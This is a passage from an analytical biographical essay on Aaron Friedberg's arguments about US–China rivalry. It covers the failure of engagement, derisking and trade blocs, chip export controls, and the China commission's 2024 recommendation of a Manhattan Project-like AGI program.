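He attributes all three failures to the party's aims. Its leaders wanted to keep their monopoly on power, restore China as the leading state in its region and reshape international rules that threatened their system. They accepted trade and foreign investment because these made China stronger, and they resisted whatever would have weakened the party. In his view, Western governments underestimated how resilient and ruthless the party was. He therefore doesn't put most of the blame on Xi Jinping, who took over in 2012. Xi moved faster and more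 openly toward goals that earlier leaders shared.

Alastair Iain Johnston, a China specialist at Harvard, countered in a 2019 article that the officials who designed engagement rarely promised it would make China democratic. They mostly wanted China to take part in international institutions and change its behavior on matters such as nuclear proliferation, and in many cases it did. He also objected to treating the international order as a single thing, since China supports some parts of it, such as the United Nations and much of the trade system, and opposes others, especially on human rights.

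Friedberg answers that leaders of both parties justified engagement in public by saying it would change China. In a March 2000 speech in favor of Chinese membership in the World Trade Organization, Bill Clinton said that China was agreeing to import "economic freedom" and that its people would demand a greater say. He also said that membership did not guarantee political reform. The architects of engagement therefore didn't promise a democratic China, as Johnston says, but they did use the prospect of one to win support for the policy, as Friedberg says. Johnston's point about the many parts of international order is a stronger objection, because anyone who calls engagement a general failure has to ignore some successes.

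Other critics say that hawks create the hostility they predict. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who was then a Pentagon official, warned in the 1990s that the United States would make China an enemy by treating it as one. Friedberg countered in *Commentary* that Chinese forces had played war games against an American enemy since 1991, according to the China scholar Allen Whiting, while American planners began to focus on China only after it fired missiles near Taiwan in 1995–96. For two decades after that, the United States mostly kept trading with China and helped it grow rich.

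The timing rules out the simple version of the criticism, but not a subtler one. Friedberg says that the 1991 Gulf War alarmed Chinese planners by showing what American technology could do, and that Washington wanted to change China's political system. Beijing could have felt threatened by both even without American hawks. *East Asia's Enduring Rivalries*, an essay revisiting "Ripe for Rivalry" almost twenty years later, similarly argues that Washington's involvement is pivotal to whether the region's rivalries persist or fade. Chinese hawks matter too. Some Americans have called Yan Xuetong, a scholar who writes about how one leading power replaces another, China's Aaron Friedberg.

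### The second Trump administration

Friedberg gives Donald Trump's first administration a good deal of credit for breaking with engagement, and Joe Biden's for continuing the tougher policy more systematically. He had hoped that Trump's second term would resemble the first. In September 2025 he said on Conversations with Bill Kristol that he could not name a senior official leading a hard line on China, as Matt Pottinger of the National Security Council had in the first term. He feared that Trump wanted a trade deal above all.

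He also rejected a "reverse Kissinger", in which Washington would befriend Russia to separate it from China. Russia had accepted the friendlier treatment and become more aggressive in Ukraine. Friedberg thinks a dislike of liberal democracy unites Russia and China, along with Iran and North Korea. He proposes instead a coalition of European and Asian democracies with American support. In the March 2026 interview he said such a coalition had been forming after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that Trump was damaging it. He thought the Asian allies would stay close to the United States because China is so near and so large, but would look for ways to hedge.

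The war Trump began against Iran in early 2026 carried some risk for Beijing, because a government in Tehran friendly to Washington would have strengthened America's hold over Gulf oil. Friedberg recalled that Chinese leaders had feared something similar when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and had then benefited for years as the Americans got bogged down there. By May he judged the new war a "net positive" for China, because it drew American forces away from the Pacific and angered allies. He didn't think it had changed the course of US–China relations, and he doubted that Beijing was counting the missile interceptors America had used to decide when to attack Taiwan.

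A few days after Trump met Xi in Beijing that month, Friedberg said on Conversations with Bill Kristol that the President had "played a weak hand poorly". Trump wanted China to buy soybeans and Boeing jets but got little, while Xi, who wanted few new concessions, got the appearance of a meeting between equals. Friedberg couldn't tell whether the United States was trying to compete with China or to calm relations, and he doubted that it had a strategy.

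Trump's later remarks about Taiwan worried Friedberg more. On the flight home, Trump described a pending arms sale to the island as a bargaining chip. Friedberg said this broke one of the Six Assurances that Ronald Reagan sent to Taiwan in 1982, a promise not to negotiate with Beijing over such sales. He expected the sale to go ahead anyway, at least at first. But he thought Beijing might now make an offer, and that people in Taiwan had reason to be anxious.

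He has never put much weight on 2027, the year by which Xi reportedly wants China's forces to be ready for a war over Taiwan. He thinks Chinese leaders act on long-term trends and believe those trends favor them, so they can wait. In May he was a little less sure. He said they might take more risks while Trump was in office if they concluded that the next president would be tougher, but he called this "pure speculation". As a counterargument, he cited their respect for America's ability to mobilize, the subject of his book on the Cold War. He believes that when Chinese officials complain of a "Cold War mentality" in Washington, they are afraid of seeing it return, though he thinks their respect for America's ability to mobilize is dwindling.

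## Economic separation, technology and the China commission

Friedberg argues against engagement on the grounds that trade made China stronger without making it friendlier. If he is right, the United States has to decide which economic ties to keep, a choice he has written about since 2019. He first proposed a list of measures for Washington and later forecast how the world economy would divide. For about four of those years, he also advised Congress on the subject as a member of the China commission.

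### Partial disengagement

Friedberg made his first detailed proposal in a report for the National Bureau of Asian Research, written with Charles Boustany, a former Republican congressman from Louisiana. *Partial Disengagement* (Boustany and Friedberg, 2019) criticized the relationship as lopsided. It said that China subsidized its own firms, put up tariffs and other barriers to imports, and restricted foreign investment in "strategic sectors", while the United States stayed comparatively open to Chinese goods and money.

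Partial disengagement means cutting selected economic and technological ties with China while keeping others. The four-part strategy combined stronger defenses against Chinese practices with investment in American research and closer work with allies. By then, President Trump had been raising tariffs on China for more than a year, and had also raised them on several allies. A Reuters story about the report, carried by the South China Morning Post as *Washington must stop trade war and work with allies to counter China*, quoted the complaint that Congress was "begging for alternatives to tariffs". Boustany and Friedberg thought the United States would isolate itself if it fought its allies and China at the same time.

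### The second China shock

Five years later Friedberg's main worry was Chinese exports. The first "China shock", a surge of cheap goods, disrupted manufacturing around the world from about the turn of the century. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Stopping the Next China Shock*, Friedberg (2024) warned that another would hit metals and textiles as well as advanced industries such as electric vehicles, batteries and semiconductors.

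China's industrial overcapacity starts with subsidies. When Beijing names an industry as a priority, provincial governments and private investors borrow heavily to build factories in it. The factories produce more than Chinese customers can use, so returns fall, debts grow and the surplus goes abroad at prices that foreign firms can't match. Friedberg cited a South China Morning Post count, based on government sources, in which the Made in China 2025 program had already met 86 percent of its goals. Chinese officials have an interest in a high figure, but China's lead in batteries and electric cars is clear without it.

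He doubted that foreigners could talk Xi Jinping out of this approach, because he thought Xi put national power ahead of prosperity. He proposed a trade defense coalition, in which countries would protect their markets together. If the United States alone puts a tariff on Chinese cars, Chinese companies can send more of them to Europe or Brazil, which increases the pressure on other countries' factories.

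### Power and open trade

Friedberg (2025), in *The Unraveling Economic Order*, gave these proposals a theoretical basis. He explained the breakdown of global trade using the work of Robert Gilpin, a Princeton colleague who had argued fifty years earlier that open world economies are rare because they need a liberal "hegemon", a state far richer and stronger than any other, with a market economy at home. Such a state can keep its own market open in a crisis, lend when others won't and protect the shipping lanes. Friedberg thought it superficial to blame the breakdown on Trump's liking for tariffs.

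An open system then undermines the state that built it. Goods, capital and technology spread to poorer countries, which grow faster. The leading state's industries face more competition and demand protection, and its voters start to believe that foreigners are cheating them. Disputes multiply, and the system may break into closed blocs. Friedberg sees one way out: the declining leader can share the work of maintaining the system with other large economies that also believe in open markets.

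Friedberg counts "two and a half eras of globalization". Britain led the first, from the mid-1800s to 1914. The half era was the Western trading system of the Cold War, which covered only part of the world. The second full era began when the Soviet bloc collapsed, and he thinks it is now ending.

Friedberg's history fits the theory less neatly than he suggests. Contrary to its prediction, Britain kept to free trade even as Germany and the United States overtook it, and by his own account a world war ended that era. The United States also lost ground to Japan and West Germany after 1945 without closing its market. Friedberg can reply that Germany's rise helped cause the war, and that a common enemy and shared values held the Western countries together. That reply makes political hostility more important than decline, which fits his view of China better.

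The figures he gives also show two different pictures of American power:

| Share of the world total | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US economic output | 30% | 26% |
| Chinese economic output | 3.5% | just under 17% |
| US manufacturing | 25% | 17% |
| Chinese manufacturing | 6% | over 30% |

The United States has lost only about an eighth of its share of world output, but about a third of its share of manufacturing. Friedberg adds an estimate that China could soon make 45 percent of the world's manufactured goods, a share no country has held since the United States in 1945. The case that America can no longer run an open system therefore rests mostly on manufacturing, and readers who think software, finance and services matter just as much will find it weaker.

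He thought the United States could either retreat behind tariffs or rebuild a partial open system among liberal states. He preferred the second, which would require Washington to give up protectionism toward its friends. But China, unlike the Soviet Union, is already deep inside the existing system, so the democracies would have to "extrude this profoundly illiberal power from their midst". This language is much harsher than what he and Boustany used in 2019.

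### Why he calls it a race

*Decoupling* usually means separating two economies across the board, while *derisking* means keeping some trade but reducing dependence that a rival could exploit. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, popularized *derisking* in 2023, and the Biden administration adopted the term. That August, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in Beijing that "the vast majority" of US–China trade and investment had no connection to national security. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Preface* to a collection on the subject quotes her and notes that only the most ardent hawks ever openly supported full decoupling.

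Friedberg developed the idea in a book for the International Institute for Strategic Studies' Adelphi series, scheduled for publication on 30 September 2026. In *Derisking Race* (2026), Friedberg argues that neither country currently wants a complete break, and that each wants to make itself less vulnerable while keeping or gaining advantages over the other. He was due to discuss the subject with Kori Schake on 10 November at an event announced in the American Enterprise Institute's *China, America, and the Fragmentation of the Global Economy* (2026).

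The word "race" fits because it matters which country escapes its dependence first. China needs advanced chips that American companies design, and American manufacturers need rare earths that China refines, which are metals used in magnets and weapons. As long as each needs the other, either can retaliate. If China learns to make the chips before the United States can refine enough rare earths, Beijing can threaten to cut off supplies with much less fear of retaliation. Both governments therefore hurry, and each sees the other's hurry as preparation for using its leverage.

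In *The Growing Rivalry Between America and China and the Future of Globalization*, Friedberg (2022) had already forecast that the world would divide into partially closed trading blocs, which might be based on geography or on shared strategic interests and political values. He thought the second arrangement "clearly the most desirable" for the United States. Members would trade fairly freely with one another and keep higher barriers against outsiders.

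### Advanced chips

Companies train large AI models on huge numbers of specialized processors. American firms, above all Nvidia, designed the best of these, and manufacturers made them with machinery that relied heavily on American intellectual property. Chinese AI developers had no equivalent domestic supply.

The first Trump administration began to use this dependence, and the Biden administration made the effort systematic. Its export controls (government limits on selling certain goods or know-how abroad) covered chips above a set level of performance and the machines for making them. Washington also pressed its allies to adopt similar rules. Friedberg supported these measures. In September 2025 he said on Conversations with Bill Kristol that the US had strong strategic and economic reasons to keep China from taking the lead in AI, and that computing power was China's "choke point".

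Companies can respond to a performance limit by designing products just below it, as Nvidia did with products including the H20, which was the subject of a long argument. The second Trump administration blocked the H20's sale to China in April 2025 but reversed the decision that summer, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Friedberg thought the arrangement looked like an export tax, which the Constitution forbids, and suspected that the main motive was to raise money for the Treasury.

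China had also been working on ways around the controls. Its developers made advances that relied less on computing power, and its government put hundreds of billions of dollars into a domestic chip industry. From April 2025, it used its own leverage by requiring licenses to export several rare earths. When Washington allowed H20 sales again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reassured critics that China wasn't getting America's best chips. Beijing took offense and told Chinese companies not to buy them. Friedberg guessed that Beijing hoped Nvidia would now lobby for permission to sell something better.

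The American Enterprise Institute's newsletter *Great Powers Collide* reported that Trump later allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. That fits Friedberg's guess, though it doesn't show that Beijing's refusal was the reason.

Supporters of the sales argue that if Chinese companies keep buying American chips, they will stay dependent on them, Nvidia can spend the profits on research, and China will have less reason to build a rival industry. Friedberg called the last claim misguided. He said the party has decided that dependence is unacceptable, so it will buy the American chips and keep developing its own.

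Friedberg is probably right about the Chinese government, whose drive for self-reliance is older than the controls. But many Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips when they could get them, and every order the controls stop is a possible sale for a Chinese competitor. Controls can hold back China's AI developers for some years while helping its chipmakers. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the value of a few years' lead in AI, which he did not try to estimate.

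### The cost of separation

Economists and other critics doubt that the benefits of separation outweigh the harms. The economist Rogoff (2024), in *US-China Trade War Will Hurt American Consumers*, called the national-security argument "undeniably compelling" but warned that unwinding trade with China would raise prices and provoke a political backlash. Uri Dadush, in WITA's *Geopolitics, Trade Blocs, and the Fragmentation of World Commerce*, favors a strategic accommodation with China and help for workers who lose from trade. Friedberg thinks Washington has already tried both persuasion and coercion and failed.

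The largest estimates of the cost are easy to misuse. Quah (2026) cites a warning by Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, that fragmentation could reduce world output by up to 7 percent in the long run, or about $7.4 trillion, but this is the severe end of a range that began at 0.2 percent. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, the political scientist McFaul (2026) says a sharp or complete decoupling would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. He favors selective decoupling, which is fairly close to Friedberg's position.

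Neither figure measures the cost of Friedberg's proposal. He makes that cost hard to estimate, because it depends on which trade Washington restricts. Almost everyone would stop selling China the best chip-making machines and keep selling it soybeans. Batteries, ordinary chips and medicines are harder cases because they are everyday goods that a country would badly need in a war.

It is also hard to tell whether derisking has worked. China's direct share of US imports has fallen sharply, but Hu and Lai (2026), in *The New Geography of America's China Dependence*, argue that many supply chains now run through countries such as Vietnam, Mexico and India and still use Chinese parts and machinery. If an American company replaces Chinese battery packs with Vietnamese ones that contain Chinese cells, trade statistics will show less dependence, but Beijing can still stop production by withholding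 the cells. A trading bloc would have to check what goods contain as well as where they come from, which would mean more paperwork and higher costs for its members.

Thomas Christensen raises a different objection in *Mutually Assured Disruption* (2023). He argues that spreading production across several countries has helped keep the peace in Asia, because a war would interrupt everyone's production, including China's. This is awkward for Friedberg, who sees China's stockpiling as a precaution against a major war. If China becomes safer from economic pressure, a war would do it less harm. Friedberg's best answer is that the United States can't stop China from derisking, and that a government which depends on its rival for essential goods may be unable to resist that rival. Economic dependence does both discourage war and weaken resistance, and nobody has a good way of measuring one effect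 against the other.

### Would allies join?

In *Fixing the Current System or Moving Toward a Value-Based Globalization* (2022), Mathew Burrows and Robert Manning replied to Friedberg's 2022 forecast, doubting that a bloc of democracies was either likely or desirable.

Friedberg saw some grounds for hope in Europe. In the September 2025 interview he said Europeans had begun to see subsidized Chinese exports as a threat to whole sectors of their industry, and were prepared to act even if it effectively meant breaking World Trade Organization rules. He thought China had little to offer them in return. It wants to sell to Europe and obtain European technology, but make most advanced goods itself. Chinese companies offer to build electric-car factories in Europe, but these would compete with European carmakers, and he didn't expect the companies to share their technology.

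He was less hopeful about Washington's actions. South Korean companies had been setting up car and battery plants in the United States, as American officials wanted. That month immigration agents detained several hundred workers who were helping to build a battery factory at a Hyundai site in Georgia. Friedberg didn't know how lasting the damage would be, but pointed out that allies are democracies too, and that an event Americans hardly notice can strengthen opponents of the alliance abroad. A country that fears American tariffs and raids has less reason to give up Chinese customers at America's request.

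### The China commission

The China commission has 12 seats. The Republican and Democratic leaders in the Senate and the House each choose three members, who serve two-year terms. Members hold hearings, travel and receive classified briefings before they write their annual report to Congress. They can recommend laws but cannot make them.

Several of Friedberg's associates served on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission long before he did. James Lilley, Arthur Waldron and Larry Wortzel, who had been on the CIA review panel with him, were early commissioners, and Dan Blumenthal, who founded the Alexander Hamilton Society with him, served from the 2006 report to the 2012 one. The commission's *Former Commission Members* first lists Friedberg for the 2022 report. He was not a member for the 2021 report, so he probably joined around the start of 2022. The 2026 list in the commission's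 *Commission Members* no longer includes him.

### The proposal for an AGI program

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission attracted unusual attention in November 2024 with the first of its ten key recommendations, which urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its *2024 Report to Congress* defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equaled people would meet the first half of this definition but not the second.

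The commissioners' specific requests were closer to the Cold War practice of paying private firms than to the original Manhattan Project, the secret government program that built the atomic bomb. They wanted Congress to give the executive branch authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the government's system for defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated orders and ordinary commercial ones.

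All 12 members voted for the full report, which had 32 recommendations, so Friedberg's vote doesn't show how strongly he supported this one. The commission as a whole is responsible for the recommendation's wording.

The journalist Garrison Lovely objected soon afterward that the commissioners had given little evidence that China's government was racing toward AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI and that countries that exploit new technology first can shift the balance of power. The report's introduction lists AI among the industries China wants to dominate, along with chips, batteries, aviation and robotics. This is good evidence of China's ambition in AI generally, but it doesn't establish the crash program for AGI that "racing" implies.

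In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected on more strategic grounds, arguing that rivals would see an American AGI project as a bid for permanent dominance and might sabotage it. This danger would remain if the commissioners were right about China, and might even be greater.

Congress had not created the program by November 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission. In the order, he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but the mission is meant to speed up scientific research with AI, using federal data and computers. The commission had also asked Congress to end the duty-free exemption for packages worth less than $800, and in 2025 Trump ended it for Chinese goods by executive order.

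The commissioners also wanted stronger export controls, a subject much closer to Friedberg's own writing. They asked for more experts and enforcement agents at the Commerce Department, and for a task force to judge whether the existing controls worked. They wanted the department to tell Congress within 30 days of licensing a sale to a company on its restricted list.

### Friedberg's own remarks on AI

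Friedberg has mostly discussed AI as a source of national power, as in his argument about chips, but in the September 2025 interview he also raised its use in propaganda. He mentioned reports that a Chinese company had experimented with AI to produce more convincing fake social media content, presumably to influence elections. US intelligence agencies had apparently found no evidence that anyone used it in the 2024 election. He was troubled that the administration was meanwhile closing government offices that worked against foreign interference.

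TikTok worried him for similar reasons. He believed its Chinese owner could use it to shape debate in other countries and collect information on Americans, and he called the evidence about its content "irrefutable". Congress had passed a law requiring the owner to sell the app, and the courts had upheld it, but Trump put off enforcing it. Friedberg was struck by how few people in either party objected.

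He did not discuss AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) or the risk of losing control of AI systems.
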